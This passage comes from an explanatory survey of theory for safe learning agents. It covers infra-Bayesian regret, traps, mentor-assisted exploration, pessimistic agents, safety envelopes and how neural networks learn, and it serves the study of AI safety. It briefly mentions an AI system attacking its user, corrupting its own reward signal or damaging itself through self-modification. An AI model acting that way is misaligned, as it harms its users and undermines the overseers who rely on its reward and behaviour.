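Infra-Bayesian hypotheses help here because they can describe the sequence partially. Suppose observations are bad at square-free positions and good at the others. One simple hypothesis is that observations are good at every position divisible by 4 or 9 and can be anything elsewhere. The worst environment under this hypothesis could make two thirds of all observations bad. The hypothesis also allows the square-free sequence, which makes only about 61% of them bad but triggers the policy's flaw at every step. If the flaw loses enough reward, the policy would have high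 regret against this hypothesis, so a learner with low regret cannot have the flaw.

This works only when some hypothesis captures most of the good things that happen. Matolcsi imagines an agent that has learned that a hot stove burns its hand and expects the worst from everything it cannot explain. Then the rain stops and it finds a coin. If no hypothesis allows for so much good luck, the regret bound no longer applies, and nothing in the theory prevents the agent from touching the stove. A hypothesis that limits the agent's average loss from the rest of the world might help, but Matolcsi could not find a workable period for the average, because a fixed period may be too short and a whole lifetime is too long for the agent to test.

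One commenter in the discussion compared touching the stove to exploration, which can look foolish but sometimes leads to discoveries such as chemistry. Matolcsi answered that this agent had already done its exploring, and that a change in the weather should not cancel what it had learned. The commenter then conceded that the regret bound does not rule out touching the stove, but argued that a natural algorithm would do so only if some plausible hypothesis recommended it. An attempt to state a stricter requirement ran into difficulties. The tentative conclusion was that an agent with a rich enough prior may have to touch the stove now and then, because it can never be sure that doing so has no hidden benefit.

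That is a better defense of the algorithms than of the theorems. Matolcsi thinks infra-Bayesianism improves on the classical theory but doubts that anyone will be able to describe a class of hypotheses detailed enough to prevent such failures and still small enough for a realistic agent.

### Agents that model each other

The difficulty is especially severe when several learners share a world. A prior has a grain of truth if it gives the true environment any positive weight. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains that if every player in a repeated game is Bayes-optimal and has a grain of truth, the players' predictions of each other become accurate. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that their play then approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

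But the condition is hard to meet. Suppose two players repeatedly choose heads or tails, and each believes that the other always makes the same choice. Each watches the other's first move and responds to it. "Respond to what I saw" is not in either player's hypothesis class, so both are wrong. If we add this policy to both classes, the best response changes, and the new one may be missing as well. The classes need to form a fixed point, meaning that they already contain the policies that are optimal for agents who use them.

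A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about the probable output of programs, including programs that consult the oracle themselves. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether it will output 1 with a probability above one half, then does the opposite of what the oracle answers. Any definite answer would be false. But the oracle may answer at random when the probability is exactly one half, so it answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, and there is no contradiction. Jan Leike and colleagues used this device in 2016 to build a class of environments that contains Bayesian agents reasoning about the same class.

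Kosoy told Filan that the solution is fragile because the agents have to be set up in advance to use the same oracle and the same kind of prior. If different companies built their agents separately, nothing would ensure that the agents matched.

Meulemans and colleagues offer an alternative, the Reflective Universal Inductor, which is a predictor that can reason consistently about universes whose inhabitants use the same predictor. Their agents have hypotheses about whole universes that include themselves, and they predict their own actions along with their observations, whereas AIXI has hypotheses about its environment and treats its own actions as free choices.

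An agent of this kind can treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will choose. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent that knows it is playing an exact copy of itself expects the copy to choose as it does, so it cooperates. A simplicity prior favors this reasoning because a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents.

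Meulemans and colleagues prove that the inductor exists and that their agents converge to a new type of equilibrium, in which each agent responds optimally to its beliefs about the universe, itself included. But the agents start from a Solomonoff prior over all computable universes, so, like AIXI, they are ideals rather than feasible learners. Kosoy's complaint about synchronisation also seems to apply, since the agents must share the same inductor.

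Infra-Bayesian agents do not need a grain of truth about each other, because a hypothesis can leave the other player's behaviour open. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, planning for the worst case is optimal. In 2021, Kosoy expected that in other games such agents would come to play only rationalizable strategies, which are best responses to some reasonable belief about the other players. Kosoy had not yet proved this.

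## Mistakes that cannot be undone

Infra-Bayesian regret bounds relax the requirement for a complete model of the world, but traps remain a problem for them too. The theorems about tabular MDPs exclude traps, and Kosoy thinks a theory of alignment cannot do the same. An AI system enters a trap when it attacks its user, corrupts its own reward signal or damages itself through self-modification. Long-term planning is also hard to understand in a world where every mistake can be corrected.

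### Two buttons

In a numerical version of the heaven-and-hell example, an agent must choose between buttons A and B. In one world, A leads to a reward of −1 at every later step and B leads to +1. In the other world, the rewards are swapped. The agent's first choice fixes all its later rewards, so no learner can do well in both worlds.

The agent has seen nothing when it chooses, so it presses A with the same probability *p* in both worlds. An agent that knew which world it was in would earn +1 at every step. Over *T* steps, the learner's expected regret is 2*pT* in the first world and 2(1 − *p*)*T* in the second. These add up to 2*T*, so at least one is *T* or more. After 1,000 steps, the expected regret in one of the worlds is at least 1,000 points, and the regret per step never shrinks, however much data or computing power the agent has.

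Kosoy points out that whether the example contains a trap depends on how the theorist divides up the uncertainty. If a fair coin inside a single world decides which button is good, even an agent that knows this world cannot predict the coin. The learner then has no regret, although its prospects are the same as if the uncertainty were about which world it is in.

A trap is an action that gives up long-term value another action would have kept. For an agent with a fixed discount factor, this is a matter of degree, and a trap is an action that loses a substantial fraction of the value. A critic objected to Kosoy that a theory that assumes there are no traps excludes every world that obeys the second law of thermodynamics, since nothing there returns from high entropy to low. Kosoy answered that a bad outcome the agent cannot avoid is not a trap, because no other action would have kept the value.

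Some priors with traps are still learnable, because the agent can safely gather enough evidence before it has to commit. But even checking whether a given prior has this property is NP-hard.

### Planning with traps is NP-hard

An agent that cannot guarantee low regret could still try to be Bayes-optimal, but according to Kosoy, this is also NP-hard, even for a modest number of hypotheses that are all small, deterministic MDPs. The difficulty grows with the number of states and hypotheses together.

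A corridor of 100 rooms shows why. Each room has a left and a right exit, and the agent cannot go back. The agent has 400 equally likely hypotheses. Under each of them, three exits in three different rooms lead to heaven, every other exit leads to the next room, and hell lies beyond the last room. An agent that knew the right hypothesis would walk to one of the three exits to heaven. An agent that doesn't know it can only follow a fixed list of 100 choices, because all it can learn on the way is that it has not reached heaven yet. Its chance of reaching heaven is the share of hypotheses under which the list includes an exit to heaven. Finding the best list is the same NP-hard problem as finding the best setting for the panel of 100 switches and 400 lamps.

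If the last room led back to the first, the agent could take every left exit on one walk and every right exit on the next, and reach heaven within 200 steps. In a world without traps, an agent can safely learn first and plan afterwards, so a simple method such as posterior sampling comes close to Bayes-optimality.

An agent that tosses a coin in every room still reaches heaven 87.5% of the time, because it misses all three exits with probability 1/8. Johan Håstad proved in 1997 that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a noticeably higher success rate on every problem of this kind, even when a perfect list exists.

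Kosoy proposes looking for the best achievable ratio for general Bayesian planning, where the ratio is the share of the possible improvement over some baseline policy that a planner achieves. If the baseline earns 0.5 on average, the Bayes-optimal policy 0.9 and an efficient planner 0.8, the planner's ratio is 0.75. Many known limits on approximation depended on the Unique Games Conjecture, which says that a certain type of constraint puzzle is hard to solve even approximately. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the conjecture, with a formal version for the proof checker Lean, as Scott Aaronson reported that month in *The Mathocalypse*. For many optimisation problems, even a slight improvement on the standard approximation is therefore NP-hard. If theorists derived a limit on Bayesian planning from the conjecture, exceeding that limit would also be NP-hard.

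### Curiosity and the cat

Theorists have also tried weakening the goal. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every computable world, it eventually does as well as anyone could from the position it has reached. An agent in hell passes this test because no action there is better than any other. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that, under an assumption about the true environment, an agent that meets even this weaker goal will be destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1.

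Cohen and colleagues assume that no agent can earn nearly the maximum reward for ever in the true world. Then, with probability 1, any given event either happens to an asymptotically optimal agent or becomes permanently impossible for the agent to bring about. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or so restricted that it can no longer destroy itself, which they call being incapacitated.

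The proof shows that the agent has to try everything again and again. Suppose it keeps finding itself at the edge of a cliff and has jumped nine times with poor results. Some computable world behaves exactly like the real one until the tenth jump and then gives the maximum reward forever. The agent's history fits both worlds. If it never jumped again, it would not be optimal in the second world, so it has to jump. The same argument applies to the eleventh jump and every later one. If each jump kills the agent with a probability of 1%, its chance of surviving 500 jumps is about 0.7%.

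This result does not apply to AIXI, which is not asymptotically optimal and may stop exploring. In an example from the paper, one action always gives a reward of ½. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or gives 0 forever. The agent initially assigns "forever" a probability of ½ and considers early steps more likely than late ones. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the uncertain action once at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59. If the action still gives 0 at step 100, the probability of "forever" is about 99%. Trying it again then has an expected value of at most 0.46, which is less than 0.5, so the agent stops trying it.

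One reader objected that people don't need to explore so exhaustively, because they know that the laws of physics will not change tomorrow. The reply was that more ordinary uncertainties still force a choice between giving up knowledge and risking destruction. The theorem shows that an agent which must eventually do well in every computable world cannot also be safe in a dangerous one, though it does not establish when the disaster would happen, and that might be very far off.

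### Can a general agent do without regret bounds?

In a discussion with Kosoy, a critic concluded that researchers should give up on guarantees of asymptotic optimality. The critic argued that these may suit bounded optimisation problems but cannot apply to steering a civilisation, where there is no second attempt. The critic thought it would be better to build something more like AIXI, with a fixed prior that suits the actual world and no guarantees about other worlds.

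Kosoy replied that giving up learnability may also mean giving up efficiency. As far as Kosoy knows, an agent can efficiently approach Bayes-optimality only for certain learnable classes. Kosoy also argued that giving up learnability would make it harder to explain why intelligent animals outcompete instinctive ones, or how evolution in a limited range of habitats produced minds that can do physics. In Kosoy's view, both facts make more sense if intelligence works in most worlds rather than only doing well on average.

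Kosoy also worries about "Bayesian paranoia", in which an agent never tests a false fear, like AIXI with a dogmatic prior. Early experimenters with electricity and chemistry could not have ruled out that their experiments would destroy the world, yet they went ahead and it turned out well. Kosoy therefore suspects that some optimism is part of rationality.

The critic answered that the surviving priors fit this world because evolution tried many, but conceded that we still need to explain why a simple prior that fits so well exists at all. The track record of science is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody would be here to discuss an experiment that had ended the world. Kosoy does not treat that record as a reason to ignore such risks, and later proposed a more careful rule, which is to be optimistic about uncertainty that can be resolved with little loss and pessimistic when resolving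 it would mean a large loss.

### Ways out

Each way out adds some information or option that the agent with two buttons lacks:

| Approach | Assumption | Guarantee | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a mentor | The mentor is safe, and lessons carry over to similar situations | Nearly the mentor's performance, with questions becoming rarer | Very many questions in complex worlds |
| Pessimism | The true world is among the hypotheses, and a mentor is available | Probably no harmful event without precedent | Intractable, and discourages useful novelty |
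| Widen a safe set | Some actions are known to be safe at the start | Safe learning, if those actions reveal enough | Learning stops if they don't |
| Prior knowledge | Somebody has identified the dangers | No disaster while learning | Somebody has to supply the knowledge |

#### Asking a mentor

Cohen and colleagues followed their negative result with an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. The more Mentee expects to learn from watching, the more likely it is to let the mentor choose the next action. It has only a finite amount to learn, so the probability of deferring falls to zero, and it eventually performs at least as well as the mentor. In a 10 × 10 grid where a fifth of the squares held permanent traps, the mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Mentee deferred on about 7% of steps and did better than the mentor and three asymptotically optimal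 agents. Its exploration is safe, but it may still enter a trap when it acts on its own mistaken beliefs.

Kosoy's version, *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, covers general environments in which the advisor knows the world and the reward function but the agent doesn't know either. Delegation protects the agent from traps and from Bayesian paranoia. In a related 2019 result for finitely many states and hypotheses, Kosoy showed that the agent can do better than its mentor, as long as the mentor avoids unsafe actions and sometimes takes the best one.

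These agents keep a Bayesian posterior over possible worlds, which is usually intractable to compute. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that doesn't use one. At each step, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks for help. Its payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, so the product of the payoffs is its chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run.

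They first prove that asking a mentor is not enough in general. Suppose situations are points on a line divided into 10,000 sections, and the agent can't use the right action in one section to work out the right action in the next. An agent that asks about only a few sections has to guess in the rest. Each wrong guess carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000. If half of the guesses are wrong over a million steps, the agent's chance of survival is about four in a million, even though the mentor is perfectly safe.

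The positive result needs two further assumptions. First, the mentor's policy must belong to a known class that would be learnable if mistakes were harmless. Second, if the mentor chose an action in one situation, taking it in a similar situation must be nearly as safe as what the mentor would do there. Plaut and colleagues call this local generalization. For example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray usually call for the same treatment.

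The agent keeps a guess about the mentor's policy. It takes the recommended action if it has seen the mentor do so in a sufficiently similar situation, and otherwise asks the mentor. The learning method limits how often the guess is wrong, and the similarity requirement limits the risk each time it is wrong. The agent requires a closer match if it expects to run for longer. As the planned number of steps grows, its total extra risk of catastrophe therefore approaches zero, as does the share of steps on which it asks.

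*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended this to earning reward in MDPs with traps and infinitely many states. It showed that the agent's regret relative to the mentor is at most about *T* times its total extra risk. If the total extra risk over 10,000 steps is 1%, the agent loses at most about 100 points. Plaut and colleagues believe their result may be the first proof that an agent can earn high reward and become self-sufficient in an unknown, unbounded and dangerous world without resets.

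But the rate is very slow. If it takes *n* numbers to describe a situation, both the regret and the number of questions grow as *T*^((2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2)), ignoring constants and logarithms. With one number, the agent asks on 1% of steps once *T* reaches 100 million. With ten numbers, reaching 1% takes 10^44 steps. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use, though they suggest that a set of examples at the start could reduce the number of questions considerably. The algorithm also has to measure similarity perfectly, which amounts to perfectly detecting unfamiliar situations, and nobody knows how to do that.

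All these results require the mentor to act safely, but not to recognise danger. Cohen and colleagues note that a person may never perform a fatal sequence of actions, simply because it is complicated, and yet fail to see the danger when a machine begins it. A mentor who demonstrates can therefore be safer than a supervisor who watches and intervenes.

#### Pessimism

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that ranks its world-models by probability and keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability reaches a chosen threshold β. It then picks the policy with the best worst case across those models.

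Suppose three models have probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%. A new plan is worth 0.9 under the first two and 0.1 under the third, while a familiar plan is worth 0.6 under all three. The new plan is better on average, at 0.82. With β at 95%, the agent keeps all three models and chooses the familiar plan, but at 85% it ignores the third model and chooses the new plan.

Since pessimism discourages exploration, this agent has a mentor too. It asks the mentor when the mentor's way of acting might be worth much more than the agent's own worst-case estimate. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and asks less and less often. For any event in a chosen class, they can also set β high enough that the agent will probably never be the first to cause the event. The designers need not describe the event, so the guarantee covers failures that nobody has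 thought of.

The guarantee applies to good unprecedented events as well as bad ones, so the caution that keeps the agent from causing a new kind of disaster may also make it hesitate to try a new cure. The agent is also intractable because it needs a posterior over a huge class of worlds, although Cohen and Hutter hope that approximations will preserve much of its behaviour.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) applies similar caution to a separate safeguard. Before an AI system acts, the safeguard estimates an upper limit on the probability that the action will violate a safety specification, allowing for uncertainty about which hypothesis is true. The safeguard can be added to an existing agent, but somebody has to write the specification.

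#### Widening a set of safe actions

Kosoy's proposal, the expanding safety envelope, gives each hypothesis a list of actions that are safe if that hypothesis is true. The agent explores at random among the actions that appear on every remaining hypothesis's list. Its observations rule out some hypotheses, which may make more actions available, and the process repeats.

Suppose a machine has three speeds. The lowest is safe under every hypothesis, but the hypotheses differ on whether the other two are safe and on how warm the machine gets at the lowest speed. The agent runs the machine at the lowest speed and measures its temperature. If the measurement rules out every hypothesis under which medium speed is dangerous, the agent can try medium speed. In the two-button example, no action is safe under both hypotheses, so the agent can never start.

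A computer can check efficiently whether this process will find an optimal policy for a given prior. If it won't, the agent could restrict itself to the most probable set of hypotheses for which the process works. Kosoy speculated that the Unique Games Conjecture might imply that the best such set is hard to find, but that a good approximation might be feasible. With a rich prior, the agent can at best establish approximately that an action is safe. Kosoy also hopes to use the method for mistakes that are serious but reversible. Ordinary regret bounds depend on the worst possible mistake, and an agent that avoided serious mistakes might learn much faster than those bounds suggest.

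Engineers use safe sets on real machines, but methods that maintain an explicit set mostly work when the policy has few parameters. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) starts from existing policies instead. Its algorithm, SOOPER, is guaranteed to stay safe throughout learning and to keep total regret bounded, and it did better than earlier methods on standard tests and on physical hardware.

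Sometimes the only known safe action is to do nothing. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that can either abstain, for a reward of zero, or follow an existing policy that may earn up to 1 or lose any amount. Similar situations give similar rewards, and the policy works well in at least one familiar situation. The agent follows the policy only when the situation is familiar enough and past results don't already show the policy to be harmful. Its regret per step vanishes if situations keep coming from the same source. If every situation is far from familiar, Liaw and Plaut prove that no algorithm can guarantee vanishing regret. Abstaining must also be safe, and often it isn't. For example, a car can't safely stop in the fast lane of a motorway.

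#### Knowing the dangers in advance

If the agent knows exactly which actions are catastrophic, it can avoid them and learn about the others by trial and error. Weaker knowledge can also be enough. Some methods start with one policy known to satisfy the safety limits by some margin, then use that margin to experiment. Their regret bounds are typically inversely proportional to the margin, so a margin one tenth the size makes the bound ten times as large.

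Human knowledge of danger seems to come from several sources. Evolution has given people a fear of heights through many falls. Parents keep a child's surroundings nearly free of traps until the child knows enough. As Cohen and colleagues put it, "Breaking an arm is fine; breaking a neck is not." Scientists use theories to predict a danger, then look for a harmless experiment that tests the theory.

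A theory that allows for traps in the world can assume that some simple policy never enters one. This is more informative than assuming that an agent will know enough to avoid each trap by the time it gets there, especially if the policy must also take little compute. Kosoy doubts that the assumption about the agent's knowledge explains anything, because it may amount to assuming that the prior is learnable.

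### Learning about computations

An agent in the corridor knows every hypothesis but still can't work out the best plan. It lacks the result of a calculation, which it can look for without leaving the first room. Kosoy's metacognitive agents are based on this idea. They act in the world, but they can also run programs of their choice and observe the outputs, learning about computations much as other agents learn about their surroundings.

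The agent's belief about the outside world can then be simple, such as "the world is a random draw from this prior", where the prior is itself a program. Its remaining uncertainty is about what programs would output. In the corridor, it could draw hypotheses at random, simulate lists of exits and learn which kinds of list tend to work. Running most programs does no lasting harm, so the agent can study computations by trial and error even if the outside world is full of traps. Kosoy hopes that the agent would come to approximate Bayes-optimal behaviour this way, and that it could also learn to improve its own learning algorithm.

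No computer can determine the outputs of all programs, so the agent's hypotheses about computations have to be incomplete. Kosoy suggests using infra-Bayesian hypotheses or string machines. Neither would make NP-hard problems easy. The agent could exploit only the regularities that its hypotheses can describe.

Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, also deals with uncertainty about mathematics. It assigns probabilities to unproved statements and adjusts them as proofs come in. A simulated market sets the probabilities so that no efficient trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum. A separate process decides which proofs a logical inductor sees and when, whereas a metacognitive agent chooses which programs to run so that it can use the answers in its plans. The guarantees for logical induction hold only in the long run, and the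 algorithm is far too slow to use. Kosoy thinks it may have a place in the theory of metacognitive agents but does not by itself answer the main questions.

For the agent with two buttons, a metacognitive design is no help, because no computation reveals which button is the right one.

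## Trained neural networks as the intermediate model

Theorists defined each of the earlier candidates first, then looked for an efficient algorithm. With neural networks, the algorithm came first. A neural network passes its input through layers of simple units, and adjustable numbers called weights set how strongly each unit affects the next. During training, the network makes predictions about examples, and gradient descent repeatedly shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. This works for text, sound and images at a cost companies can afford. Neural networks may therefore already be the model between toy settings and AIXI, although nobody can yet describe this kind of learner mathematically.

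### Two versions of the proposal

Kosoy told Petillo that networks apparently learn some hypothesis class that captures many real-world phenomena. This class depends not only on which functions a network can express but also on which of them gradient descent can reach, and so on the loss landscape, which is the error as a function of all the weights for a given data set. Gradient descent provably finds the lowest point of a bowl-shaped landscape. A network's landscape is not bowl-shaped, yet training usually reaches a good solution, and theorists can only partly explain why.

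If theorists could describe the class, it would be an obvious candidate for the frugal universal prior. Kosoy does not work on this directly but hopes that others will solve the problem, so that the theory of agents can include the answer. Strong conjectures about how networks learn might be enough.

AIXI Labs describes language models, networks trained to predict the next piece of a text, as the best approximation of AIXI known so far. It seeks a theory of what these models do rather than a way to make them more like AIXI, and would if anything argue against training them for that.

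A network that minimises its average error over many sources of data must make Bayesian predictions, which links it to AIXI. Suppose half of the training sequences come from a fair coin and half from a coin that always lands heads. After three heads, the second coin is eight times as likely as the first, so the best prediction gives heads a probability of 17/18. A network with the lowest possible average error must give the same answer. Its weights are fixed after training, so it must compute this answer from the three tosses in its input. In effect, its prior is the mix of sources in its training data. If those sources were all computable processes, weighted by simplicity, the network would predict as Solomonoff's method does.

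Human writing is not such a mix. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) objects that low prediction error is weak evidence for the comparison. Any good predictor exploits statistical regularities, so its success does not show that it weights programs by their length. This counts against the AIXI Labs version more than against Kosoy's, which requires only that networks have some rich prior that they can learn efficiently.

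### Why training ought to fail

In the simplest networks, a unit fires when a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold. A second layer can check whether every unit in the first layer has fired. A bank could use such a network to approve a loan only if the applicant meets every condition on income and debts.

*The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) describes a 2009 theorem that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn all functions of this kind from examples if the number of conditions grows as any fixed power of the number of inputs, however small. The theorem assumes that a certain problem about finding short vectors in high-dimensional grids is hard even to approximate. A well-known encryption system depends on the same assumption.

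The argument uses public-key encryption. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt zeros and ones, producing any number of examples that pair a coded message with its content. Whoever holds the secret key can essentially build a small network that decodes the messages. If a learner could predict the content of new messages from the examples alone, it would break the encryption. This holds whatever method the learner uses and whatever form its answer takes, so a cleverer architecture does not help.

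Even functions that depend on very few inputs can be hard to learn. If a label depends on ten inputs out of 1,000, there are about 2.6 × 10^23 possible sets of ten. According to the same survey, if certain cryptosystems proposed in 2010 are secure, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn every function whose number of relevant inputs is proportional to the logarithm of the total number of inputs.

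According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), such theorems show that a rich class of networks can encode cryptographic problems when nothing is assumed about the data, not that networks are unlearnable in practice. Real data must therefore have some structure that coded messages lack. One way to look for this structure is to train networks on artificial data from a known source.

### Training on random programs

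In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues tried to train networks to approximate Solomonoff's method. They generated random programs in a language with seven instructions, ran each for up to 1,000 steps and kept up to 256 symbols of output. They then trained networks of five designs and three sizes to predict these outputs, using 64 million sequences for each network.

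In a separate test, they trained networks on data from random context trees, for which context-tree weighting gives the best possible predictions. The largest transformer, the type of network used in most language models, matched its performance. The transformer had learned this calculation from examples, whereas Veness and colleagues had to program it into MC-AIXI-CTW.

Nobody can compute the best possible predictions for the random programs, but larger networks did better, and all of them beat a loose benchmark calculated from the programs. Transformers trained only on these programs also became slightly more accurate on a set of 15 other tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings.

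The resemblance to Solomonoff's method had clear limits. Transformers failed on context-tree sequences four times as long as those in training, while LSTMs, an older design that reads one symbol at a time and updates a memory, still did well. Grau-Moya and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that their networks are universal, as Solomonoff's method is.

In *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, Bloem (2025) replaced the programs with randomly initialised networks and fed the output of some into others. A transformer trained on the resulting data predicted better than chance on six data sets it had not been trained on. On some of them it beat a simple statistical model that uses only the last few characters, and its performance improved with scale.

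Most random programs do nothing interesting, so in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) trained a second network, the generator, to choose programs for the learner. The generator earns a high reward for a program if training on the program's output would move the learner's weights in the direction they have recently been moving. A program can be difficult just because it prints noise, so the reward isn't based on difficulty alone, which the team considered first.

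Although the learner never trained on natural data, its error on text, images, speech and melodies fell steadily as Cowsik and colleagues used more computation. The rates were comparable to those of networks trained directly on such data. The learner improved much more slowly when trained on programs drawn from a fixed simplicity prior. Within 512 rounds, the generator had found programs for the Fibonacci numbers and for quadratic and cubic sequences. None of these appeared in a sample of 164 million programs from the fixed prior.

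This suggests that the frugal universal prior needs more than a preference for short programs. Only a small share of short programs are worth learning from, and the set of useful ones changes as the learner improves.

The experiment was small, with fewer than 25 million weights per network, and the team used text and DNA to choose the training settings. Artificial data from hand-designed grammars gave better results on text and code but worse results on images and sound. Self-play also cannot teach facts about a particular world, such as who won an election.

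### Small average errors and large rare ones

Real networks only approximate the ideal Bayesian mixture. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) calculates how much this approximation can increase prediction error. Let η be the network's excess loss over the ideal predictor, in bits, summed over a whole sequence. Averaged over the training sources, the approximation increases the total squared prediction error by an amount proportional to η. For a single source with weight *w* in the training mix, the increase can be as large as η/*w*, ignoring constants.

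Suppose an opening string has a probability of one in a billion under the training mix. If a network guessed blindly for a million steps after this string, its average loss would rise by at most a thousandth of a bit. But in a world that always starts with the string, those guesses would produce a total squared error of 500,000. If that world has a weight of about one in a billion, the ideal predictor's total error there is at most about 21.

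A network can therefore score extremely well on average and still fail completely in a rare situation. Extra training on rare but important sources reduces this risk by increasing their weight, though someone has to know which sources those are. Li and Teng see their theorems as a justification for such training.

### How much structure a limited learner can extract

Kosoy's proposal needs a measure of the regularities that a network can learn. One candidate is epiplexity, the length of the program in the shortest time-limited description of the data. Finzi and colleagues search through trained networks because they cannot search through all programs.

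A quick estimate of how much information a network has absorbed is the area between its training loss curve and its final loss. If the loss falls in a straight line from four bits per symbol to two over a million symbols, the network has absorbed about a million bits. The area is near zero for random data, because the loss never falls, and small for very simple data, because the loss falls at once. A more rigorous method trains a second network on samples from the first and counts the bits needed to specify those samples, which takes two to ten times as long. The quick estimate is typically several times larger, but the two methods mostly rank data sets in a similar order.

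Finzi and colleagues tested the idea on cellular automata, rows of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own and its two neighbours' colours. A network saw a random row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later. The three rules they tried are equally short but gave very different results:

| Rule | Behaviour | Unpredictable information | Epiplexity | Loss during training |
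|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Periodic | Low | Low | Falls quickly, then levels off |
| 30 | Chaotic | High | Low | Makes no progress |
| 54 | Complex, with recurring patterns | Medium | High | Keeps falling |

Another experiment reproduced the cryptographic obstacle on a small scale. The network had to predict the result of four steps of rule 30 on 32 cells, with some of the starting cells hidden. The computation needed for training grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, as it would if the network had to try every combination of their values (1,024 combinations for ten hidden cells).

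As in the Game of Life, a learner with limited computing time may need a longer description than the true one. With rule 54, networks that predicted the final row directly seemed to learn more and more about the patterns that travel along the row and collide. Beyond a certain amount of computation, a network that worked through the intermediate rows became the better choice, and the measured epiplexity fell sharply, probably because this network had learned the short rule. A prior that contained only the shortest exact description of each world would lack the shortcuts that a learner needs when it doesn't have time for the full calculation.

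The order of the data matters too. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on chess games written as the moves followed by the final position, or as the final position followed by the moves. The second order is harder to predict because the network has to infer how the game reached that position. It also had higher epiplexity. After further training, networks that had learned from the second order were much better than the others at judging which player was ahead, and about equally good at chess puzzles.

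With equal computing budgets, ordinary text had more epiplexity than chess games, and small photographs had the least. More than 99% of the information in the photographs, such as exact pixel values, was unpredictable. Text's higher epiplexity may help explain why training on it transfers so widely, although Finzi and colleagues stress that high epiplexity does not guarantee success on any particular task.

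Epiplexity is measured using neural networks, so it is more useful for comparing data sets than for explaining networks. It shows how much a network has learned from text but does not identify the hypothesis class that makes that learning possible.

### Theorems about the learned class

Kosoy guesses that the helpful structure is compositional, but one formal version of this idea is too broad. According to *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026), every efficiently computable function is compositionally sparse, meaning it is built from functions that each take only a few inputs. That includes decryption functions, which no efficient learner can learn if the encryption is secure. Deep networks can represent all these functions compactly, but gradient descent may never find them.

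A target is easier to learn if the learner can discover its parts one at a time. Suppose inputs are +1 or −1, and the target is *x*₁ + *x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃, which theorists call a staircase function. The first input correlates with the target by itself, so the learner can find it first, then look for inputs that matter in combination with it. If the target is only the product *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃, no single input or pair of inputs gives any information about the target.

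*Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (Ren, Dandi and Lee, 2026) proves a result of this kind for a more realistic family. In a random hierarchy model, a grammar might expand a label such as "kitchen" into objects, each object into parts, and each part into smaller features. A network receives only the lowest level and has to recover the label. Under mild conditions, a deep network can learn to do this efficiently. Each layer learns one level of the hierarchy if the labels give it a clear enough signal about that level.

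*Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (2026) proves that another class of hierarchical models is learnable. For any polynomial-size circuit, it constructs a corresponding hierarchical model that gradient descent can learn. The cryptographic barrier still applies, because the paper does not show that a network can learn the circuit from its inputs and outputs alone.

Singular learning theory, founded by the statistician Sumio Watanabe, studies how many settings of the weights give nearly the same function. Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by the same weight *a* twice, so it computes *a*²*x*. If the correct multiplier is 0, any weight between −0.1 and 0.1 gives a multiplier within 0.01 of it. If the correct multiplier is 1, the weight has to be within about 0.005 of 1 or −1 to get equally close. The range of weights that works for 0 is therefore about ten times as wide as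 the two ranges for 1 combined, and about 100 times as wide with a tolerance of 0.0001. A Bayesian who starts with evenly spread beliefs about the weight will favour the solution at 0.

Watanabe proved that, with many examples, such a learner prefers the kind of solution with the lowest value of approximately

*n* · *L* + λ · ln *n*,

where *n* is the number of examples, *L* is the solution's average loss and λ is its learning coefficient. The more room a solution takes up, the smaller its λ. In ordinary statistical models, λ is half the number of weights, but in networks it can be much smaller. In the tiny network, it is 1/4 for a multiplier of 0 and 1/2 for a multiplier of 1.

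The formula implies a form of Occam's razor that weakens as data accumulate. Suppose a crude solution loses 0.01 more per example than an accurate one, but its λ is 10 lower. The learner favors the crude solution until it has about 9,100 examples, then switches to the accurate one. Some researchers hope that such switches explain sudden changes when real networks are trained.

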